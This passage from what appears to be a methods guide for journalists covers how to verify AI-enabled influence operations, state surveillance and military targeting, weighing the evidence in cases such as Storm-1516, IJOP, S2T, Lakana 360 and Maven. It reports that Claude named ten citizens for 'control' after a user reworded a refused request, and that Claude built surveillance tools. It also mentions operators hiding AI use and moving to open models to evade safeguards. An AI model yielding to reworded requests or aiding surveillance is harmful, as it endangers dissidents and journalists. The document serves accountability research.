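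Suppose 1% of shuffled pairs score at least 0.4. The sixty accounts form 1,770 pairs (60 × 59 / 2), so about 18 pairs should score that high by chance. If 900 do, popularity does not explain the scores. The same cut-off would be useless for searching a whole platform, because 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, and about 500,000 of those would reach it by chance.

### Fans, activists and news agencies

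Shuffling treats users as independent, but people have friends, tastes and causes. Fans of a singer agree on an hour to push a hashtag. Activists paste a message that their organisation sent them. News sites publish the same agency story within minutes of each other. For example, MPR News, a Minnesota broadcaster, ran the Associated Press story *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) on its site. All of these would score far above the shuffled data, but as *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out, not all coordinated patterns come from manipulation.

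Comparing the accounts with a real community is therefore a harder and fairer test. Suppose 30% of pairs among known members of the minister's party also score at least 0.4. Among the sixty accounts, 51% of pairs do, which is about 50 times the rate in the shuffled data but only 1.7 times the rate among party members. The score is good evidence that the accounts are connected, but not that they are fake.

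Timing also needs to be compared with normal activity. On Telegram, Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that half of all forwards happened within about two hours of the original post, and one in ten within about two minutes. A repost within two minutes is therefore not unusual there. Bursts of posts after major news are also normal. On the first day of the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, the channels posted ten times as many messages about the conflict as on a typical day that summer.

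Cho and Yoon's comparison of posts from two presidential debate nights, one in 2016 and one in 2024, is flawed because the posts came from different kinds of sources. The 2016 posts came from known Russian troll accounts, while the 2024 posts came from a general collection about the election. Cho and Yoon grouped each night's posts by meaning, then measured how many words the posts in each group shared. The average Jaccard score was 0.99 in 2016 and 0.27 in 2024, which they consider consistent with operators using generative AI. But one of the 2024 groups contained 1,372 posts about Taylor Swift endorsing Kamala Harris, and fans and opponents reacting in their own words would also produce a low score.

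Investigators need ordinary users' posts for comparison, but these became harder to get after X ended free access to its data interface in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in August 2024. An investigator who can see only the suspicious accounts can calculate their scores but can't tell how unusual those scores are. Telegram still lets researchers download public channels, but it publishes no data on the accounts it removes, so researchers lack a list of confirmed operations to test their methods on.

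### When every message is different

Operators can now have AI agents reword every message, which makes text matching much less useful. To measure the effect, Antonakaki and Ioannidis had a language model write campaigns, inserted them into their real Telegram data, and checked which detection methods found the campaigns. Searches for identical text, shared links and close timing failed once the campaigns reworded their messages, dropped the links or spread the posts out. Comparing messages by meaning still found loud campaigns, even across languages, but missed quiet ones. This method also wrongly flagged channels with some political views more often than others, so an investigator should check its error rate for each side of a dispute.

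The researchers repeated the test in a simulated Telegram where language models wrote all the messages, and every method failed. The simulated channels' ordinary messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, so the campaigns did not stand out. A method may therefore perform very differently in a simulation than on a real platform.

Links between operators can also become harder to find. Anthropic describes operations in which shared instruction files let people produce matching content without contacting or knowing one another. But rewording a post does not change when someone created the account, where its profile photo came from, or which accounts usually share its material. An operation that runs websites also needs domains, hosting and bylines.

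### The LKM network

The fake news sites that Anthropic attributed to the French agency LKM left many traces of this kind. The roughly 70 sites posed as local newsrooms, each with a matching X account. More than 250 other fake accounts commented on their posts. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, some original and others rewritten from real journalism. The operators sometimes slanted the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences.

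Anthropic detected coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. The table lists the main clues and what else could explain them.

| Clue | Where an outsider could look | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The operators registered the domains within ten weeks | Public registration records | The investigator searched only for new sites |
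| The sites ran on shared hosting behind one deployment | Server addresses, security certificates, identifiers in the page code | A web company hosts many clients |
| Near-identical articles appeared within three minutes | Article timestamps, news feeds, web archives | The sites buy stories from a news agency |
| The journalists did not exist | Searches for their names and photos | The writers used pen names |
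| The commenting accounts dated from the same period as the sites, and many had AI-generated photos | Public X profiles | New users wanted privacy |
| Prompts demanded a fixed format and exact lengths | Nowhere public; Anthropic saw them | An ordinary publisher automated its work |

The hosting evidence could be very strong or very weak, depending on what the sites share. Thousands of unrelated sites can share a server address, so an identifier that belongs to one customer's deployment is much stronger evidence of a connection. Anthropic published such an identifier for this network and says it ties the sites to a single account. Outsiders could have found it earlier only if the sites exposed it to visitors.

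The registration dates count as further evidence only if the investigator found the sites another way, for example by starting with the matching articles and then discovering that the domains were all registered within ten weeks of each other. An investigator who found the sites by searching for domains registered that summer would learn nothing new from the dates being close together.

An outsider could probably have shown that many of the sites belonged to one operation. Naming LKM would have been harder, because public registration records often hide the owner. That might have required a mistake by the operators, such as an advertising account shared with the agency's own website, or a leaked invoice.

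### Checking whether an author exists

In an operation that OpenAI named "No Bell", a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote articles about African politics. Many of these articles appeared on African news sites under the name Dr Manuel Godsin. According to his biography, he had a PhD from the University of Bergen in Norway and worked at the "International Centre for Political and Strategic Studies".

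OpenAI's investigators found no mention of him in Norway's national research database or the university's library, which would usually hold a thesis or other publications by someone with a doctorate. They also found his photograph on a Russian legal networking site, on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. Apart from 53 articles with his byline, they found no credible evidence that he existed, and an earlier online report had concluded that he did not. Anyone could have made these checks. The profile suggests where the operators got the picture, but not that the student was involved, so an investigator should not publish the student's name.

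Facebook's page histories provided more clues. A page called "Kenya Watchtower" had previously been named "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators had bought it from an unrelated supplier. A few of the operation's pages showed administrators in places including Russia and Ukraine. In another operation, a page posing as an Argentine news outlet gave an editorial address in Argentina but had administrators in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. Such locations are useful leads, though a genuine outlet may have staff abroad.

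The No Bell user sometimes told ChatGPT to avoid em-dashes, apparently to hide the use of AI. Someone had removed the dashes from one article published by a Ghanaian news site, which garbled a sentence where a dash had followed the word "ceasefire". OpenAI could compare the article with the original in its records, but a reader of the site would have seen only missing punctuation, which faulty publishing software can also cause.

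### The Talarico video and Storm-1516

The man in the Talarico video called himself Zyon Lewis, the name of a real former student of Talarico's. According to *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* (Sellers, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, the X account was created in September and posted two videos on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas. About 15 marketing bots then spread the post, followed by larger political accounts, including one with more than 185,000 followers.

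The evidence that the video was fake is strong. The day after it appeared, Lead Stories reached the real Lewis by phone. He said that he was not the man in the video, that Talarico had never abused him, and that he suspected someone had used pictures from his Facebook account. A commercial detector scored the two videos as 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. Lewis's denial is better evidence than these scores, because a detector cannot be used to determine whether an accusation is true.

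Linking the video to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation, took different evidence. One clue was that its plot resembled that of a video from the 2024 presidential campaign, in which a man accused the vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz of assaulting him when Walz was his teacher. AAP's *Deepfake or cheapfake?* explains that this man was also an impostor, posing as Matthew Metro. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said of the Talarico video that "the story is recycled". But the Walz video was widely reported, so anyone could have copied the idea.

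Linvill also found that accounts sharing the new material had previously shared Storm-1516 content, as MPR News reports. An imitator would find this sharing history harder to copy than a plot. The history is weaker evidence if the accounts sell their services to several clients, or if ordinary partisan accounts often shared the same older content. An investigator could measure how often they did by checking a random sample of similar political accounts.

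YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) reports that Graphika attributed the videos to Storm-1516 with high confidence on 21 October, and that Clemson University and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, reached the same conclusion. Their agreement is reassuring, but the three findings are not independent if they all relied on the same accounts and the same resemblance to the Walz video.

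The government's evidence is secret. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees, said on 21 October that they had received a classified report on Russian interference earlier that week. According to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), the report found that Moscow was using AI tools to undermine trust in candidates and the elections. Sellers adds that Warner named Talarico as a target. These statements support the claim that Russia was campaigning against Talarico, but agencies may have written the report before the video appeared. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, which had publicly identified Russian videos in past elections, did not respond to the Associated Press. The public case for attributing the video to Storm-1516 therefore rests on the researchers' work, and the further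 inference that the Russian state was involved relies partly on earlier investigations of the group.

### The celebrity deepfakes and Matryoshka

A different Russian network, Matryoshka, was already spreading fake videos of celebrities. In early September 2026, Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, warned about clips in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts, Cher and others appeared to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats. *Russian Operatives Clone Sarah Jessica Parker to Stop Democrats Voting* (Shalev, 2026) describes how the operators took real footage of Parker, replaced her words with a cloned voice and added CNN's logo.

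Investigators can often expose videos that imitate news outlets by looking for the original footage and checking whether the outlet published them. Lead Stories' *FAKE New York Times Videos Of Alyssa Milano, Rachael Harris, Sean Astin* (2026) debunked several that carried the New York Times name and the slogan "All Democrats Are Criminals". The shared slogan and branding suggest that the videos have a common source, but a copycat could reuse both. Tracking the accounts that post the videos first, as Bot Blocker does, gives better evidence.

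NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, also separates public from classified findings. The public findings are that a network posted two waves of apparently AI-generated videos on X and Bluesky within a week, and that Graphika attributed them to Matryoshka, also known as Operation Overload. US intelligence's finding that the Kremlin had authorised a new influence campaign is classified. Outsiders can test the public findings but have to take the classified one on trust, because posts on X can't show who authorised them.

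The operators also targeted people who exposed them. Shalev reports fake clips in which the journalist Brandy Zadrozny appeared to retract her reporting on the campaign. Anyone who finds a retraction like this should check it against the journalist's outlet.

### Measuring reach

View counts are a poor measure of an audience. According to Meduza, which cites Bloomberg, some Russian bots' posts gained up to 200,000 views in their first hour and then stopped gaining them, with almost no likes or reposts. Popular posts normally collect reactions and keep gaining some views, so this pattern suggests that the operators had inflated the counts. One platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, which Anthropic linked to a company in Istanbul, had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive.

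The Talarico video had more than 850,000 views on its first day, and Meduza reports over 1.3 million for one post. These figures count views rather than people, and bots helped spread the video, so the number of voters who saw it may have been much lower. An investigator can compare replies and reposts per thousand views with those of similar accounts, and read a sample of the replies to see whether real people wrote them.

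Chatbots can also spread a false claim without adding to the view count. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. Almost 24 hours after the Talarico video appeared, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI Overview summary above Google's search results all repeated the false claim. The article attributes this to a data void, a period when a new claim is online but few reliable sources have addressed it. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 meant to influence the chatbots.

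Chatbots do not usually perform this badly. In *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, Huo (2026) reports a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. Timing may explain part of the difference, since a chatbot can only find a rebuttal after someone has published one. To measure this kind of spread, an investigator would have to ask several chatbots the same neutral questions every few hours and save the answers.

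### The Breakout Scale

Investigators often summarise an operation's reach with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo developed in 2020 and the Brookings Institution published. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. A Category Two operation either uses several platforms without reaching new communities or reaches new communities on one platform. In Category Three, the content reaches new communities on several platforms. It reaches mainstream media in Category Four, and well-known people amplify it in Category Five. A Category Six operation triggers a policy response or another concrete action, or includes a call to violence.

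The scale helps analysts avoid overstating the threat from fake accounts. Anthropic put the LKM network in Category Two because it found no sign that the articles had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. The scale measures where content spreads, not its volume, so the number of articles (8,913) did not affect the grade.

The scale can hide large differences in audience, because a single article that hardly anyone reads can get the same category as a daily broadcast. OpenAI put No Bell at the low end of Category Four because African news sites had published its articles, although one of its Facebook pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none. Anthropic gave the same category to a Russian operation in the Central African Republic whose content went out daily on an FM radio station.

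Analysts may also apply the categories differently. Anthropic placed a fake-news operation in Bangladesh in Category Three because videos matching its output appeared on several platforms. It found no evidence that the videos had reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them, which sounds closer to Category Two. No category covers a chatbot that repeats a claim, and none measures whether people believed what they saw. An analyst who assigns a category should therefore publish the evidence for it.

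### Using language models in an investigation

Investigators use language models to sort large collections of posts, translate them and group them by meaning. They have to measure a model's accuracy on the posts they are studying, as they do with detectors.

Suppose a model sorts 20,000 posts, keeps 2,000 as relevant to the electricity ruling, and rejects 18,000. The newspaper reads a random 200 from each pile and finds 180 relevant posts in the kept sample and 4 in the rejected sample. That implies about 1,800 relevant posts among those kept and 360 among those rejected, so the model found about 83% of the relevant posts (1,800 / 2,160). Only about 2% of the rejected posts were relevant, but the model rejected so many that it missed hundreds. If the missed posts came mostly from quieter accounts, the newspaper would get a distorted picture of the operation.

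Machine translation is useful for finding leads, but a fluent speaker should check any phrase that an attribution depends on. Meduza used an AI model to translate its article on the deepfakes from Russian, and says that an editor reviews every such draft. Investigators should also compare posts in their original languages where possible, because a model may give two unrelated writers the same phrasing when it translates them.

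A model can combine a post's meaning with information about who interacts with whom. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes one such system, FraudSquad, which adds text embeddings to a network of reviews to find coordinated spam. An investigator can use the combined score to find suspicious accounts, but still has to rule out fans, activists and news agencies that post about the same subject on the same schedule.

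The most serious risk is that a chatbot will invent a connection. Google's AI Overview repeated the accusation against Talarico and cited sources that did not mention it. A chatbot asked how two websites are connected could likewise give a plausible answer and cite a real page that does not support it. An investigator should open and save every cited page, and should leave a connection out of the network diagram if no domain record, archived post or other document supports it.

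## Finding AI-enabled surveillance

When police use AI to recognise faces or sort social media posts, they produce no articles or posts for outsiders to study, and the people they watch often never find out. Investigators therefore look for contracts, sales material, the software itself, servers, cameras, and signs of what happens to the people under surveillance.

### Bought, installed and used

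Claims about surveillance often merge three separate findings: that an agency bought a system, that it installed the system, and that it used the AI function on a particular person. Suppose the newspaper investigating the energy minister hears that police used face recognition to identify people who protested against electricity prices. A contract would show only that the police bought the system. The table lists the evidence the newspaper would need for each finding.

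| Finding | Supporting evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Police bought the system | Contract, award notice, payment or shipping record | The supplier never delivered, or police bought a version without face recognition |
| Police installed it | Acceptance certificate, maintenance invoices, an app on officers' phones, a live server | The system was a trial, or police left face recognition switched off |
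| Police used it on a protester | Search log, match report in a court file, testimony from the officer who ran the search | Officers had already identified the protester in another way |

How police treated the protesters is also evidence, but only when compared with what would happen by chance. Suppose police visited 40 protesters at home, and 36 of them had walked past a police camera. If half of all the protesters passed a camera, we would expect about 20 of the 40 to have done so by chance. The excess suggests that the cameras helped police identify people, but officers posted at the same corners could have identified them instead. A mistake by police can be more revealing. If they question someone who closely resembles a protester but was abroad that day, a false match by software is a plausible explanation, although a human witness could make the same error.

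### Tenders, brochures and leaked files

Many governments publish tenders, which describe what an agency wants to buy, and award notices, which name the winning supplier. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) used procurement notices to identify the supplier of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police surveillance system in Xinjiang, western China. The supplier was a wholly owned subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor. These documents are good evidence of who sold what, but a tender may describe functions that the supplier never got to work.

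Brochures are weaker evidence because companies exaggerate. *When your “friends” spy on you* (Rueckert, 2023) describes a confidential 93-page brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories found among more than 500,000 leaked Colombian military documents. The brochure advertised face recognition, automated analysis of opinions, fake accounts for infiltrating private groups, and phishing that could switch on a target's camera. One diagram showed how to pick targets from a "database of known activists".

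The reporters traced the brochure to a company called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace by matching its graphics and technical terms to the company's website. A reseller also confirmed that it had sent the Colombian military a proposal through an intermediary, whose name appeared in the file's metadata. These checks make a forgery unlikely, but the Colombian files prove only that the military received an offer, not that it bought the tool. The reseller said the army had not hired it, and a source who confirmed that the army planned to buy such a tool did not know which one it had chosen.

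The evidence from Bangladesh is stronger. Trade data showed that an S2T subsidiary had apparently made a shipment to the country's military intelligence directorate in December 2021 or January 2022, so the reporters called the directorate a "probable client". A shipping record alone does not show what the software did after it arrived.

According to Rueckert, Colombian military intelligence used a monitoring tool from Voyager Labs to profile dozens of journalists between 2018 and 2019. But the existence of a profile does not show which parts software generated and which parts an analyst added.

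### Taking an app apart

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) collects data about people in Xinjiang and sends officials the names of those it flags as suspicious. Officials use a mobile app to enter information and receive instructions. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it, which means working out what it does from its code and data. They examined a single version, published on 20 November 2017, and rebuilt many of its screens.

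The screens showed what officials had to record, down to a person's exact height and the colour of their car. They also showed what could trigger an investigation, such as unusually high electricity use, a phone registered to someone else, or leaving one's registered area without permission. The app labelled 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many virtual private networks (VPNs). Human Rights Watch concluded that many, and perhaps all, of the surveillance practices appeared to break Chinese law.

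The investigators checked the app's origin because a forger could have planted a fake. The app contained a copyright notice naming a company that CETC then owned, and its digital certificate matched the one on another app the company had officially released. Anyone can copy a notice, but signing an app with the company's certificate requires its private key. A person who knew the real app also recognised the screenshots, which Human Rights Watch published so that others could examine them.

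Together with official media reports of officials using the app, this is strong evidence that the authorities had put the system into operation. Interviews with former residents provide some of the evidence that it was used on particular people. Officials visiting homes typically asked whether families owned exercise equipment and how they contacted relatives abroad. These questions match the information the app collects, though other official apps might have prompted them.

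The investigators had no password and did not connect to the servers, so they could not see how the central system chose whom to flag. Some of its triggers could have been fixed rules, such as an alert whenever someone crosses a boundary, so the app is not proof that the system used machine learning. The investigators also could not calculate an error rate, because nobody outside the police could check the flags against what people had done.

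### Exposed servers and infected phones

Internet scans can find surveillance systems that their operators failed to protect. A scanner contacts many internet addresses and records which ones answer and what software they run. Public search engines store these results, so an investigator can often look for a product's name or login page without contacting the server.

In February 2019, the Dutch security researcher Victor Gevers found an open database belonging to SenseNets, a Chinese face recognition company. It held records on more than 2.5 million people, including identity card numbers and addresses, and about 6.7 million location records from a single day. Records that tie named people to places and times are much stronger evidence of use than a login page, which might belong to a demonstration or a decoy. A scan has no general error rate. It misses every system behind a working firewall,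 so its count is a minimum. Investigators also have to check each apparent hit for test data.

In phone forensics, an examiner copies the logs from a suspected target's phone and searches them for traces of known spyware, such as unusual program names or connections to servers that earlier investigations identified. In 2021, Amnesty International examined 67 phones whose numbers appeared on a leaked list linked to customers of NSO Group, which makes the Pegasus spyware. It found signs of infection on 23 and of attempted infection on another 14. The other 30 tests were inconclusive, in some cases because the owner had replaced the phone.

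Those figures don't measure how common Pegasus is, because Amnesty used a leaked list to choose which phones to examine. They don't measure the method's error rate either. An examiner can estimate the false positive rate by looking for the same traces on phones whose owners are unlikely targets. If none of 300 such phones shows a trace, that rate is probably below 1%.

Pegasus is spyware, not an AI system, so an infected phone shows that someone could collect the owner's messages, but not that AI then sorted or summarised them. Proving that requires evidence from the operator's side, such as the resulting dossier.

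### Counting cameras

Cameras are the most visible part of a surveillance system, but few cities publish a full count. Sheng, Yao and Goel (2021), in *Surveilling Surveillance*, estimated the number in 16 cities with a computer vision program that looked for cameras in 1.6 million Google Street View images. On test images, 42% of the objects it flagged were not cameras, often street lamps or parking meters, so people checked every detection. The program also missed 37% of the cameras that were there, and the researchers had to correct for those statistically:

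estimated cameras = n / (c × r)

Here n is the number of confirmed cameras, c is the share of the city's roadside that the images cover, and r is the share of visible cameras that the program finds (0.63). In New York, 100,000 images each covered about 29 metres of one side of a street, or 2,900 km in total. The city has 16,362 km of road, and so 32,724 km of roadside, which makes c 2,900 / 32,724, or 8.9%. With 556 confirmed cameras, the formula gives about 10,000, close to the published estimate of 10,100.

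The researchers published a standard error of 400 for New York, but they calculated it as if r, the share of visible cameras that the program finds, were known exactly. They measured r only in San Francisco. If r were 0.5 in New York, the estimate would rise to about 12,700. Because of a coding error, the researchers also used the oldest suitable images instead of the newest. For cities such as Seoul and Tokyo, the images they used could date from as early as 2007.

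Estimated density ranged from 0.16 cameras per kilometre of road in Los Angeles to 0.95 in Seoul. In the ten American cities, cameras were more common in neighbourhoods with more minority residents, even after the researchers adjusted for land use. These figures exclude indoor cameras and many small ones, such as doorbell cameras.

Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the images cannot show whether a camera works, who owns it or who sees the footage. The images also can't show whether face recognition software analyses the footage, since that software usually runs on a server elsewhere. The newspaper could use a camera map to decide where to look, but it would still need a contract for the software or a record of a search to connect a camera to AI.

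### Anthropic and the S2T brochure

Anthropic's 2026 report on misuse added evidence from the development of surveillance tools, which the company could observe because the builders were using Claude. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was being used to build a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. It concluded that S2T, or someone acting for it, was responsible.

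The user gave Claude batches of about 25 posts and asked for each author's location, political leanings and demographic group, with a confidence rating for each answer. The platform sorted people into six groups, including clerical, military and diaspora, and produced briefings in formal Arabic with recommended counter-narratives. The user also created material for more than 255 fake accounts, though Anthropic did not find that anyone had used them in an operation.

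Anthropic says these findings independently corroborate the 2023 investigation by Forbidden Stories. They do support the investigation's description of what S2T builds, provided that the user account really belonged to S2T. Anthropic's description of the case does not explain how it linked the account to S2T, so outsiders have to take the link on trust. The resemblance to the brochure would be weak evidence by itself, because the Colombian military met seven companies that sold broadly similar tools. If 90% of S2T's projects and 60% of its competitors' projects would fit the brochure, a match would multiply the odds that S2T was responsible by only 1.5.

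Anthropic caught the project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used the later steps in the brochure, such as phishing, against real targets. It thinks the customers were probably in the Gulf but doesn't name them. The case therefore shows that a company was developing a capability, but doesn't establish that a government had bought it.

### Lakana 360 in Mali

The consultant who built Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service probably worked alone, with Claude doing most of the engineering. The platform covers all three national mobile operators and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It is designed to recognise a person's voice after they change SIM cards, flag people who use encryption or VPNs, infer secret meetings, and match people against the national biometric register.

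Anthropic states that the intelligence service installed the platform, which runs on local models, so the ban on the consultant's account did not disable it. The figure of 25 million SIM cards is the platform's coverage, not the number of people officers have looked up. Anthropic's public report does not identify anyone on whom officers used the system. Other organisations have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. These cases show how dangerous such a tool could be, but they do not show that Lakana 360 played a part.

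Mali's government does not appear to have replied publicly, and no one appears to have checked the platform independently. Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) both repeat what Anthropic reported, so they add no further evidence. Staff at the mobile operators might be able to confirm Anthropic's account, because capturing calls on that scale would normally require access to the operators' networks.

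The case also suggests that surveillance may become harder to find through paperwork. A large supplier produces brochures and has dozens of employees, including salespeople, who might leave a trace or talk to a reporter. One consultant with an AI subscription leaves far less evidence. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios for *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some users had moved to open models, where the company can't see their activity, after its safeguards hindered them.

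### Arman in Iran

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units in Iran, which it linked with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security bodies. The units shared no code or staff, but both recorded their surveillance in a case-management system called Arman. A person's file contained their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab labelled "action".

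One unit used Claude to build a web interface for Arman from the system's source code. It also analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. A provincial unit in Qom built tools to identify people, including a Firefox extension, disguised as a prayer-times utility, that collected users' identities from social networks.

The source code is good evidence that Arman exists, because an outsider would be unlikely to have it. The list of 39 accounts shows that the unit used its AI-assisted analysis on particular people, although Anthropic does not report what happened to them. The first unit's claim to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year needs more caution, because an agency may inflate such a number to impress its superiors, and nothing shows that AI was involved in every case.

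The Firefox extension offers outsiders the best chance of checking Anthropic's account. A researcher who obtained a copy could reverse-engineer it, as Cure53 did with the Xinjiang app, to see what data it collects and where it sends them. Until someone does, Anthropic's account is the only support for the link between the extension, the Qom unit and Arman.

### Briefings for Chinese officials

The cases from China include the clearest examples of a model selecting or profiling specific people. In one, Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the authorities' term for suppressing unrest. After the user reworded the request, Claude named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from petitioning the government, questioning them coercively or monitoring them closely.

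Anthropic can tell from its records that the model produced the list, but not whether police acted on it. The company calls the user a police academy student in one passage and a police academic in another. The user's role matters because a prompt for a training exercise could look much like one for an operational plan. Axios reported that "the Chinese government" had used Claude to pick possible targets, a stronger claim than the evidence about this user supports.

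Other users had Claude write briefings that followed official templates. One automated system processed from 15 to more than 30 news articles a day, scored them for political sensitivity and sometimes recommended action that only a state could take. A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad and asked Claude for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. The bureau then turned its method into a manual, which included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst for the state.

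A template is only moderate evidence of who a user works for, because a contractor would use its client's format and an outsider might copy one. Access to restricted data is harder to fake. According to Anthropic, a municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to query a government surveillance database. Readers cannot confirm this from the published account.

In Syria, the people targeted may hold evidence. A China-based user collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and looked for people with access to Uyghur armed units, noting which were short of money or had relatives in Xinjiang. The user then tried to recruit some of them, using Claude to draft messages in Syrian Arabic and translate the replies. Anyone who kept the messages could help confirm the operation, but a reporter who contacted them might expose them to the armed units, the Chinese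 authorities or both.

### Protecting sources and the people watched

Evidence of surveillance usually contains information about the victims or the person who leaked it. Human Rights Watch changed the names of the former Xinjiang residents it interviewed and withheld their ethnicity, place of origin and interview location. Removing a person's name is often not enough to hide their identity. In a town of 40,000 people, the description "a teacher in her thirties" might fit about 30 residents. If one person in 50 has recently returned from abroad, adding that detail probably leaves only her.

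Publication can also bring retaliation. When Colombian journalists reported on the military's secret profiles, one of them found a picture of a coffin stuck to his car, and reporters' relatives and sources also received threats. Journalists at another outlet, Rutas del Conflicto, learned that the military had profiled them, and many stopped using bylines or posting on social media.

In Mali, anyone who could confirm Anthropic's account faces serious danger. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *In Mali, 2 more journalists arrested under cybercrime law for criticizing authorities* (2026) reports that the authorities imprisoned two prominent journalists in June 2026. An engineer who phones a reporter about Lakana 360 might be using a network that the platform monitors. A reporter should meet such a source in person where possible and leave out any technical detail that only a few employees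 could know.

Leaked databases and target lists need similar care. An investigator who finds an exposed database can often prove what it contains by recording the types of data, the number of entries and a few redacted examples. Copying all of it would create a second collection of the victims' data and might break the law. Publishing a target list would help the operator by telling everyone whom the state considers suspicious. Where it is safe, investigators should privately warn the people on the list before publishing the story, because the operator may react as soon as it appears.

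## Establishing that AI was used in military targeting

An army can use the phone and location records its state collects for surveillance to help choose whom to attack. To show that AI played a part, an investigator has to establish which step of the targeting process used it, but most records of those steps stay inside the military.

### From collection to strike

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how the US military plans strikes. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources, along with a "no strike" list of places such as schools. Specialists match weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the database into a war plan. Operations staff then send orders to the units that carry out the strikes.

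The main American software for AI-assisted targeting is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, computer vision models mark possible targets in drone or satellite footage with a yellow box. The user selects one, and the software compares the aircraft and weapons that could strike it. Language models let users question the data in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. US policy still requires people to select every target.

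| Step | What AI may do | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Flag objects in images, sort intercepted calls | Detection log with the model's version and score |
| Nomination | Rank people or sites as possible targets | Author and edit history of the target file |
| Approval | Summarise the case for a strike | What each reviewer opened, and for how long |
| Weapon choice | Rank the available aircraft and munitions | The options shown to the operator |
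| Strike | Steer the weapon or pick a target on board | Memory of a recovered weapon |

"The army used AI in the strike" could refer to any of these steps, whether a model translated one intercepted call or put the victim's name on a list.

### Why the strike itself seldom shows it

Fragments can identify the weapon used in a strike, and satellite images can narrow down when the strike happened, but neither these nor the crater can show whether an analyst or an AI model proposed the target.

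In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, US helicopters fired on a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha, killing two men and maiming a third. The survivor told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the Maven software had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Reporters had known the location and interviewed the survivor years earlier, but they could not have learned about the software from anything at the scene.

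Wreckage is more useful as evidence when the AI runs on the weapon. Anthropic describes a Russia-based team that was developing drones whose onboard model could select targets without human approval. If investigators recovered such a drone, its memory might hold the model and a log of what it detected. The model alone would show only that the drone could choose targets. Investigators would also need the log to show whether the model or a remote pilot chose the target.

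### What the other evidence is worth

Testimony from operators is often the only evidence of how people used a system. An officer who approved targets can describe how much time they spent on each and what happened when they disagreed with the software. But each officer sees only part of the process, and may want to shift blame to a machine or a superior. If the officers are anonymous, readers also have to trust that the reporter properly verified their identities.

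Contracts show that a military could use a system. In March 2026, The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, inferred from Palantir's software integrations that US analysts were "highly likely" to have used Claude in the campaign against Iran. That inference is reasonable for the campaign as a whole, but access to a system does not show that anyone used it in a particular case, as with surveillance contracts.

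Official statements are the strongest evidence when they contain embarrassing admissions. General praise for AI is weaker evidence, because commanders and contractors benefit from appearing fast and advanced. Investigators should also read denials closely, since "A human made the final decision" can be true even if a model proposed the target and the human spent only seconds on it.

Satellite images and casualty databases record what an attack hit and whom it killed. They can expose a false account of a strike or reveal a change in the pattern of attacks, but they provide only indirect evidence that AI was used in targeting.

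### When strikes rise from 10 to 100 a day

A sudden rise in the number of strikes is a common reason to suspect AI. In an invented case, an air force has 20 analysts who each work ten hours a day. They need ten hours to prepare a target, and the lawyers approve half of what they prepare:

approved targets per day = (analyst hours per day / hours per target) × share approved

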